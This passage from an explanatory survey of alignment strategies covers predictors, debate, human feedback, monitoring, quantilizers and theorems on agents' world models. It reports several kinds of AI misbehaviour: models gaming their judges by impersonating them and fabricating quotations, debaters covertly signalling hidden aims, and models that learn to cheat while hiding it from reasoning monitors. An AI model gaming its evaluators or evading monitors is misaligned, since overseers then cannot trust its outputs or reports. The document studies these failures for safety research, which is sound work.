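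Scientist AI also needs the network to connect factual statements to the right parts of its learned world model. It might instead treat "the diamond is in the vault" as meaning that a careful observer would think so, which is the human simulator problem again. Bengio and colleagues assume that the network will learn the factual interpretation because a single fact can explain many people's reports, but they say this needs testing. They accept that the design only partly solves eliciting latent knowledge, since a network might have beliefs that it can't express in words. The guarantee also covers only hidden goals in the predictor, so an honest predictor may still approve a poisonous chemical if the data contain no sign that it is poisonous.

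Scientist AI is still at an early stage. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio described two sets of experiments. One trains small models from scratch and compares them with ordinary models of the same size. The other fine-tunes existing models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a frontier model would cost billions. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources. Bengio is also trying to extend the guarantees to agents, by asking the predictor which actions would probably achieve a user's goal safely.

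### A readable world model with no agent attached

Ruthenis earlier proposed reading the world model inside a trained AI, and now hopes to produce a standalone one. *Research Agenda* (2025) describes a world model written in symbols, with no part that chooses actions. People could study it like a huge codebase combined with a textbook of new physics, and might use it to learn how to interpret neural networks completely or how to align more powerful AI.

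The method is compression. The shortest program that exactly reproduces a huge and varied dataset, written in a language people understand, such as Python, would avoid repetition by defining each general pattern once and reusing it. If the program needed concepts unknown to people, it would have to define them in Python first, and Ruthenis expects the shortest definitions to consist of small steps that people could follow. An opaque neural network would make a long definition, because each parameter would add to the program's length.

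This reasoning relies on a form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world divides into simple parts at each level. Ruthenis offers human thought as evidence, since people understand an economy or a body by breaking it into pieces. But people recognise faces without being able to write down how, and the shortest description of such regularities might be a large table of numbers. Ruthenis acknowledges that parts of human world models may be accessible only to intuition, but expects that people could eventually understand all of the new world model.

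In September 2025, Ruthenis considered the theory of learning a single abstraction well developed, at least when the data contain many samples of the same structure. Real data are less uniform; the text on a newspaper's front page, for example, refers to different events each day. To collect samples of a structure, a program must recognise it in new places, which requires having already learned some structures. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to solve this problem. The compression process could also be dangerous, because a search powerful enough to find a world model might itself develop goals. Ruthenis optimistically estimated that the work would take three to five years.

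### Conditioning a predictor

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask what people could safely do with a predictor without first solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They treat a language model as something like the predictor in the SmartVault. Its "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into internet text and then into training data. A prompt acts as a condition, and the model predicts what else would be observed if that text had appeared. For example, a prompt could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for a report from a year later, and the model would have to predict what the researcher did in between to write it.

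This strategy relies more heavily on a learned, coherent world model than any other in this section. It requires a world model in the stronger sense because the predictor has to infer the hidden situation that probably produced the prompt, then predict what would be observed next. A collection of heuristics might just produce a report that resembles other reports. An incoherent model might predict different results for two prompts that describe the same situation in different words.

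Hubinger and colleagues think large language models must represent more than the author of a text, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect models to represent distant events in less detail, because modelling those events improves text prediction only slightly. But they also say a language model might be something else, such as a loose collection of heuristics or a deceptive agent seeking power. They say that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, we can't safely do anything with it, because its behaviour in new situations could be arbitrary.

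Even a very good predictor can answer a question the user didn't mean to ask. People can specify only observations, so they can ask what follows if a news site reports a cure, but not what follows if the cure works. Hubinger and colleagues also imagine a prompt in which Evan Hubinger leaves the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knew little about him might infer that he was moving home to his family, while one that knew he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake. The two models would then predict very different worlds from the same prompt, and the user might not notice.

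Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the model will predict the output of another AI. Suppose it predicts that AI systems will write 5 percent of research papers, and that one AI paper in 10 will be brilliant, compared with one human paper in 1,000. If someone asks for a brilliant paper, the model will give an 84 percent probability that the author is an AI. If that AI would be malign, a model that predicts accurately will write what a malign AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues suggest choosing conditions that make a human author more likely, but the user has to guess how the model will interpret them.

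They nevertheless considered this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models, partly because prediction is a simple goal to train into a model. They were unsure whether a model remains a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Today's leading models have had far more reinforcement learning than those of early 2023, so that doubt now matters more.

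### Who supplies the model, and what an error costs

| Strategy | Source of the world model | Who can inspect it | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | People, often with help from AI | Experts, if it is explicit | The verifier approves a harmful output; monitoring may catch the error in time |
| Scientist AI | Training on labelled facts and claims | People can question it and read its explanations, but may miss beliefs it can't put into words | A wrong answer, which the safety check may approve because it uses the same predictor |
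| Standalone world model | An automated compression process | Anyone able to learn its concepts | People follow bad advice, unless they test it first |
| Conditioning a predictor | Ordinary language-model training | Nobody directly; users see only its predictions | Convincing text about the wrong situation, or text that a malign AI would write |

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a readable world model may be easier to build than a readable agent, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But people wrote the rules of chess, while they would first have to discover the rules of biology. An AI trained on enough data might make good predictions about biology long before anyone could write those rules down.

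## Debate and other strategies that judge outputs

People may be able to judge an argument about biology even if they can't write down a model of biology. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who decides which of them to reward. The judge reads only what the systems say, not their activations, so nobody has to find a world model inside either system.

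### How a debate works

In a debate, two systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge chooses the system that gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater gives up because it doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, since that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

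A full comparison would also cover beaches, the weather in February and every possible reply to every point, but the debate follows only one sequence of points and replies. If both debaters are good, that sequence is informative, because each had a reason to steer the argument towards the weakest point in the other's case. The two may also give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

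Their theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Replace the judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, $H$ can answer the questions in the class P. If a system may propose a solution $x_0$ for $H$ to check, the class grows to NP. If an opponent may then reply with $x_1$, the proposer wins only if some $x_0$ survives every reply. More turns continue the pattern:

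$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

Perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE with a polynomial number of turns. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, a debate can settle how many primes there are below $2^{300}$, although nobody could check that many numbers. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. After about 300 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

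The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob can point to the wrong half only if he knows how many primes each half contains.

### What the debaters have to know

A debate can reveal a fact only if a debater has found it and can express it in statements the judge can check. In the SmartVault example, a debater that represented the thief's fake screen could win by telling the judge about it. If neither debater represented the screen, or neither could describe it, the judge would not learn about it.

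In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano wanted a mechanism that would let people learn anything a model knows. They distinguish knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning, which debate is suited to, from knowledge gained by generalising over many examples. An experienced doctor, for example, may be right to be 90 percent confident in a diagnosis without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check line by line. Debate therefore depends on a system being able to explain the relevant part of what it knows.

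### Would inconsistent debaters still favour the truth?

Irving and colleagues' only formal experiment, now mainly of historical interest, suggests that debate works much better when the dishonest debater must commit to one answer. The judge was a small classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters could see the whole image. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They couldn't misreport a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with random pixels and 88.9 percent with a debate. In another version, the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The honest debater then won only 74.4 percent of the time. With four pixels, the three figures were 48.2, 85.2 and 59.7 percent.

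Ordinary language makes it harder to hold a debater to a consistent position. A debater might claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. It lists 2, 3 and 5 when challenged on the lower range, and 5 and 7 when challenged on the upper range. Each answer is defensible on some reading of "between", but together they count 5 twice.

Barnes and Christiano propose cross-examination as a remedy. The organisers save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement, and its opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. A dishonest debater must either settle all the details beforehand, which makes the flaw easy to see, or risk contradicting itself.

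Cross-examination helps the judge find the truth only if honest debaters are more consistent than dishonest ones. A system that relies on a patchwork of heuristics might give contradictory answers to the same question while trying to be honest, and its opponent could quote both. The judge would then tend to favour the more consistent debater, even if that debater was lying. If both contradicted themselves equally often, cross-examination would reveal little, though the judge could still check individual facts. So debate doesn't require a coherent world model, but it probably works better when the debaters have one.

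Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, give some idea of how consistent debaters are. They asked four language models 300 moral and opinion questions in different wordings and dropped every question on which any model changed its position, which left only 145. On these, the models were more persuasive when they defended their original position, which is encouraging. However, when they were given a description of the judge and could choose a side, they tended to choose the one the judge seemed likely to favor. An AI grader also rated their arguments more highly when they argued against their own position. The questions had no agreed answers, so the study can't show whether the debates favored true answers, and an advantage for sincere debaters would do so only when their beliefs are correct.

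### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A debater can construct such an argument by picking a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports their answer, then repeat the process. Eventually they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. They don't need to know which subclaims are false.

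Factoring gives a cleaner example. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. Fast tests can show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that no range contains one. Both debaters know that this is false of some range, but they would have to factor the number to find out which. If the honest debater challenges one range, it will probably contain no factor, and the dishonest debater will appear to be right.

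The judge can't solve this problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. The problem remains even if the honest debater has a good world model, because its concepts may let it quickly recognize that a conclusion is false without helping it find the mistake in an argument built from different concepts.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, whereas the original proposal could require an exponential number. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written this way can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when a version that an AI can judge is short.

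### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the honest opponent has to do. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then says whether a probability is too high, too low or about right, and chooses a subclaim to break down further. They continue until they reach a question that a person can answer. Alice's reward grows with the error in Bob's probability, but only if she correctly said in which direction it was wrong.

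Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. He can still reject Alice's conclusion, because he knows one of the ten is false. Alice will probably pursue a true subclaim, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, his error falls to about 1 point, so she gains very little from hiding it.

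Unfortunately, Bob can also cast doubt on the parts of a correct argument. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that can withstand small doubts, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable one. If each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of differing from the truth, then an argument with stability $\rho$ satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

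Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Erasing that majority would mean overturning a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If those studies were chosen at random, each favourable study would have a 25 percent chance of being overturned, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has a $\rho$ of 100. A 1 percent chance of error at each step could guarantee that the proof fails, if exactly one step is wrong each time.

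Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator can, on average, hold off a dishonest prover without using vastly more computation, even if the prover's argument is unstable. The protocol rejects correct conclusions that have only unstable arguments, which is a safer mistake than accepting false ones. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

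The guarantee gets weaker as the argument gets deeper. With a $\rho$ of 4 and a depth of five, the honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of $1/4^6$, or 1/4,096, when the maximum is 1. The estimator's errors must be smaller than that, and its computation grows with the inverse square of the allowed error and exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step. No one has yet shown that the protocol works with trained networks.

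Another condition is close to an assumption about world models. For the honest prover to win, a single strategy must answer every subquestion in the breakdown correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that such an AI in some sense "knows" the answer. Nobody has to read this knowledge from its activations, but the knowledge must be consistent, so a system that answered the main question correctly and then contradicted itself on the details wouldn't qualify.

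Even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, debate controls only part of what the debaters do. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater with a hidden aim can choose among acceptable statements to serve that aim and still win. In the paper's model, the debater shifts its probability estimates slightly in each round, by too little to lose, and so conveys information about something the judge never asked about. The total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper suggests checking for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which makes this signalling harder but doesn't eliminate it.

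### Experiments with AI judges

Experiments before 2025 gave mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text they had too little time to read in full. Later studies by Julian Michael, Akbir Khan and their colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. A 2024 study from Google DeepMind found much smaller benefits when nothing was hidden. Some of the earlier gains may have come from debaters supplying missing evidence rather than from judges reasoning better.

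*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests when debate helps if nothing is hidden. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was right. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which only the AI that wrote the solution argues for it. In three of five pairings of models, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a correct solution and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Rebuttals had no measurable benefit beyond that of the critic's opening statement.

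Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern makes sense because a critic is useful if it has information that the judge lacks but can verify.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that weak judges may do better if the AIs work through their disagreement together. This beat debate by an average of 6.3 percent for the weakest of three judges, but did slightly worse than debate for the two stronger ones. Cooperation seems risky as a safety method, though, because two AIs with the same hidden aim could agree on something false.

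These studies used finished models, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate for training, its intended purpose. They trained a model of roughly the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the comparison run, the model only had to convince the judge that its solution was correct, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60 percent of the way through training it did so almost every time.

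In the debate run, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent for a model rewarded by an answer key. The gain over training without a critic is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. This matters more because on tasks without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

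Critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments they won almost every time by writing at length, until the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. When the judge was weaker, critics made up quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. Even a judge that resists exploitation would not be enough to show that the trained system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives a fuller argument. According to Elasky and colleagues, that argument also needs assumptions about whether training explores enough and converges.

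### Experiments with human judges

The two newest studies with human judges are from October 2026. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of the 507 participants across all experiments to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a conversation with a single AI adviser made no significant difference. When small groups combined their votes using the best weighting the researchers found, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

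This is an improvement, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. AI judges in the same study started with much higher accuracy and benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop may have been due to chance.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could sway human judges. Each of 369 people read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or a technique that gives undue weight to early information. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Speaking order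 mattered more, with judges right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second.

Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, and they told the debaters to use the tricks. The study therefore shows that people are vulnerable to such tricks, but it doesn't measure how often trained debaters would use them. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for judges who gave only other reasons. A protocol that directs judges to checkable facts might do better, though perhaps the people who noticed the physical evidence were already more skilled judges.

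### Human feedback and the evaluator's beliefs

Most developers judge outputs in a simpler way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the original model to score well on those predictions. They don't need to know whether it has a world model. They rely on people to recognise good answers, and on generalisation, where what the model learns from those answers carries over to new situations. Developers also rely on this when they train a model to accept correction.

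People can't always recognise good behaviour. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes gave it credit when it was only hovering between the ball and the camera. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest that designers who knew what the evaluators believed could treat their praise as evidence in favour of grasping.

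Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features. Write $R_i$ for how much the evaluator values feature $i$, $\lambda_i$ for how far the feature is really present, and $\epsilon_i$ for how far the evaluator believes it is present. The value of the behaviour and the evaluator's rating of it are then

$$\text{value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i, \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i.$$

Suppose the features are "grasping" and "hovering", and an evaluator mistakes hovering for grasping and rates it 10. Ordinary training would treat hovering as worth 10. Designers who know about the mistake can work out that grasping is worth 10, but they learn nothing about the value of hovering, because this evaluator never believes that the hand is hovering. A video from the side that made the hovering obvious would supply the missing rating. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's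 beliefs about everything they are shown linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur.

This method needs a way to tell what the robot really did and a model of the evaluator's beliefs, the same knowledge that would let a human simulator deceive people. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a large pretrained model, because they don't expect anyone to specify all this by hand. This could work provided that a linear function can translate the model's features into the evaluator's in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. The proposal is still theoretical, but under it a method that began with people rating outputs would again depend on a network having human concepts in decodable form.

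### Written principles and written reasoning

Developers can also have an AI evaluate outputs and tell it what to look for. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. An AI evaluator then compares answers by the same principles to provide the reward. This makes the standards easier to inspect and change, and greatly reduces the need for human labels. The method requires an evaluator that understands the principles and can tell when an answer breaks them. The model that impersonated its judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when the evaluator isn't competent enough, and clearer principles might not have helped.

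Evaluators can also judge each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. This catches a model that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, which comparing its answer to an answer key would miss. The method assumes that the model writes down its reasoning, that the evaluator can follow each step, and that the written steps are the ones that matter. Asking for steps without evaluating them isn't enough. When Kenton and colleagues had their model number the steps of its solutions but still rewarded it for the final answer, accuracy peaked lower than without the numbering and then fell quickly. Long arguments also bring back the obfuscation problem, since an evaluator who checks only some of the steps may miss the bad one.

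People can also monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions as it works, which has had some success. Like one of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' audit, a model that Kenton and colleagues had told to mislead the judge sometimes gave itself away, with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

A monitor of this kind relies on the model writing its plan down, rather than on finding the plan in the model's activations. The model is more likely to write its plan down when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, and less likely to if developers train it to produce reasoning that looks innocent. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. A monitor can therefore be more trustworthy if developers don't train the model on its verdicts.

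### Quantilizers

Every strategy so far in this section depends on someone recognising bad outputs. Quantilizers, proposed by Jessica Taylor, limit the harm from outputs that nobody recognises as bad. The designers start with a base distribution of actions they consider reasonably safe, such as those a careful employee might take. The system ranks these actions by how useful it expects them to be and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

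If $q$ is 1 percent, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any kind of harm, whether or not anyone has thought of it,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm from quantilizer}] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}[\text{harm from base distribution}].$$

If the employee would cause a disaster once in a million actions, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000 actions. An ordinary maximiser has no such limit, because the disastrous action may be the one that looks best, and the maximiser would then choose it every time.

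The system may use a world model to rank the actions, but the bound holds even if the ranking is completely wrong. It does need a safe base distribution, and a language model trained to imitate the employee might not provide one. If the language model proposed harmful actions one time in a thousand, the quantilizer could choose them 10 percent of the time. Risk also adds up over repeated use, so a limit of one disaster in 10,000 actions still allows a risk of nearly 10 percent over 1,000 actions. Raising $q$ makes the system safer, but also makes it behave more like the employee, which limits the benefit of using it.

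## Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Unlike debate, retargeting a search and eliciting latent knowledge rely on structure inside the AI. Their supporters therefore want to know whether world models are bound to appear as AI systems become more capable, whatever experiments on today's systems find. Several theorems support a version of the claim that they are. These theorems guarantee that a capable enough agent has certain information about its environment, but most don't guarantee that it stores the information in a form people could read or edit.

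### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied regulators, such as a control tower that responds to aircraft. The state of the system, $S$, and the action of the regulator, $R$, together determine an outcome. The best regulators are those that make outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy. The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators follows a fixed rule from states to actions:

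$$h: S \to R$$

To prove this, suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could make outcomes less varied by favouring the action whose outcome is more common, so it isn't one of the best regulators. In any given state, the best regulators therefore choose only among actions that lead to the same outcome, and the simplest of them always takes the same action.

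Conant and Ashby call the rule $h$ a model of the system. This is a very weak sense of "model", because a regulator that does the same thing in every state also follows such a rule. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth points out that the regulator only has to behave as if it worked out the system's state and then chose an action, without actually working out the state internally. He also offers a modified theorem, with conditions under which the simplest optimal regulator does have to build a model. But a trained neural network is rarely optimal and almost never the simplest solution, and Conant and Ashby accept that a needlessly complex regulator can do equally well without being a model.

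Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that doesn't require optimality and covers any agent that keeps things within an acceptable range, such as a thermostat that holds a room between 19°C and 25°C. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from its sensors. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer's choices. The observer also has to know how the agent and its environment work before attributing any beliefs, so the theorem is little help to someone hoping to learn from the agent.

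### Agents that cope with changed conditions

Newer theorems prove stronger conclusions by assuming more about the agent. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) assumes that the agent makes good decisions after its environment changes, without retraining. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the new patients, so good decisions depend on knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms.

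The proof recovers this knowledge by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that treating an ill patient is worth 3 and treating a healthy one −1. We tell the agent that a patient comes from the ordinary ward with probability $1-p$, and from a ward where everyone has been cured with probability $p$. As we raise $p$, the agent stops treating at $p = 0.5$. Treating and not treating must be equally good at that point, which is possible only if half the patients on the ordinary ward are ill. By changing other variables in the same way, we can work out which variables affect which others.

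Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision tasks of this kind, the choices of an optimal agent determine the full causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the agent falls short of the optimum by a small amount $\delta$, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing from the model.

The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with every change to any single variable and with random mixtures of these changes, although it may be told which change has occurred. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't alter the environment the agent is judged on, such as classifying an image. This excludes agents that move around and change things, the kind that most concerns alignment researchers.

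### Recovering a world model from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is about agents that act on an environment and must pursue many goals in it. The environment has finitely many states and rules that don't change over time. The agent can see the environment's full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth $n$ is the length of the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The agent must also choose its actions deterministically.

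Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner sometimes gets stuck on the raised edge of a carpet, and we want to recover what it has learned about its chance of getting over.

1. We give it an either-or goal. It must drive at the edge ten times, and it succeeds either by getting over at most $r$ times or by getting over more than $r$ times. Its first move, left or right, commits it to one of the two.
2. We repeat this for each $r$ from 0 to 10. When $r$ is low, "more than $r$" is the better bet. When $r$ is high, "at most $r$" is better.
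3. We note where its choice switches. If its real chance of getting over is 70 percent, an optimal robot switches at $r = 7$, because seven or fewer crossings are then more likely than eight or more. From the switch alone, we can infer that the chance is between about 65 and 74 percent.
4. We do the same for every state, action and possible next state.

The result is a table of transition probabilities, which is a world model in the stronger sense, since it covers how the state changes. If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate, then

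$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If a transition has a probability of 50 percent and an agent with a failure rate $\delta$ of 10 percent can manage goals of depth 101, the error in the agent's model of that probability is at most 7.5 percentage points. The same bound holds for an agent with a failure rate of 90 percent if it can manage goals of depth 901. So even a rather unreliable agent needs an accurate model if it can manage goals of sufficient depth.

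Richens and colleagues prove, however, that if an agent optimizes only for the next step, we can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from its choices, even if it is optimal. It can choose the action most likely to work without representing how likely that is.

They also tried the method on a trained agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem would predict. This is encouraging, though an environment with 20 states is very small.

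### Recoverable does not mean readable

Richens and colleagues say that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, since its choices depend on them. This is true only in a loose sense. We needed eleven answers from the robot to learn about the carpet edge, and for each one its activations only had to distinguish "more" from "at most", so the 70 percent figure might not appear in its activations on any single occasion.

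The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 either-or goals for each, a look-up table of 100,000 first choices would contain everything the recovery procedure uses. An agent that ran on this table and a list of routes between states would contain a world model according to the theorem, but not by Li and colleagues' definition, which requires a simple function that computes the state from activations.

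A real network probably wouldn't use a table with a separate entry for each goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so such a table would soon be impossibly large. A network with limited memory would plausibly answer many goals from one shared representation, but that is an additional argument about how networks save memory, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

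The gap matters most for strategies that read activations. An alarm for the nursery has to work from the activations on one occasion, and retargeting needs a single concept that the robot's planning refers to. The theorem doesn't guarantee that those activations are enough or that such a concept exists. It is more useful for guaranteed safe AI, which needs a world model for its verifier but can use one from any source. Richens and colleagues suggest this use, and the method needs no access to the agent's weights.

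Even there, I would expect trouble with an agent nobody trusts.

The procedure assumes that the agent is pursuing the goals it receives, but an agent with a hidden goal could choose differently while people question it. People also have to describe the goals in terms of states they can already name, so the method can't reveal concepts they lack. And the agent may know almost nothing about rare events, which are often the ones a verifier would care about most. For a transition with a probability of one in 1,000, the bound at depth 101 and a 10 percent failure rate allows an error nearly five times as large as the probability.

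The recovered model describes how the environment behaves, which may differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. This second result assumes that the agent has a model.

### Random choices, hidden states and memory

Three papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that agents can only partly observe. For agents that choose at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. This makes sense because an agent that chooses between the two halves of an either-or goal by coin toss achieves at least half the best success rate, and its choices reveal nothing.

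*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over a set of tests. Partial observation then causes a new problem, because even perfect bets on whether an event will happen need not reveal its probability. An agent makes the same bet whether the chance is 60 percent or 90 percent. The remedy is to have the agent choose between betting on the event and betting on a lottery with known odds, and to vary those odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, an optimal agent's choices reveal the probability with a typical error of at most 5 percentage points.

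Nayebi also proves that an agent's memory must distinguish two histories if they call for opposite, confident bets. If two successful agents remember only what their bets require, each one's memory can be translated into the other's. This resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the translation may be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter and colleagues showed that a match means little when the mapping can be that complex. The result also covers only distinctions that affect how well the agent does on the tests. If no test depends on whether the diamond is real or fake, the agent need not remember which it is.

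*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that aren't told which environment they are in. Imagine two houses with identical hallways, where the charging station is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A robot vacuum cleaner that does well in both must have something different in its memory in each house when it reaches the hallway. But the difference could be as small as "turn left" versus "turn right", with no map of either house. To show that the local dynamics can be decoded from memory, Yamin and colleagues also have to assume that the memory is good enough to predict the value of every action for a rich set of test goals. The result depends heavily on that assumption, and the resulting decoder may not be simple enough to serve as a probe.

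### What optimal prediction requires

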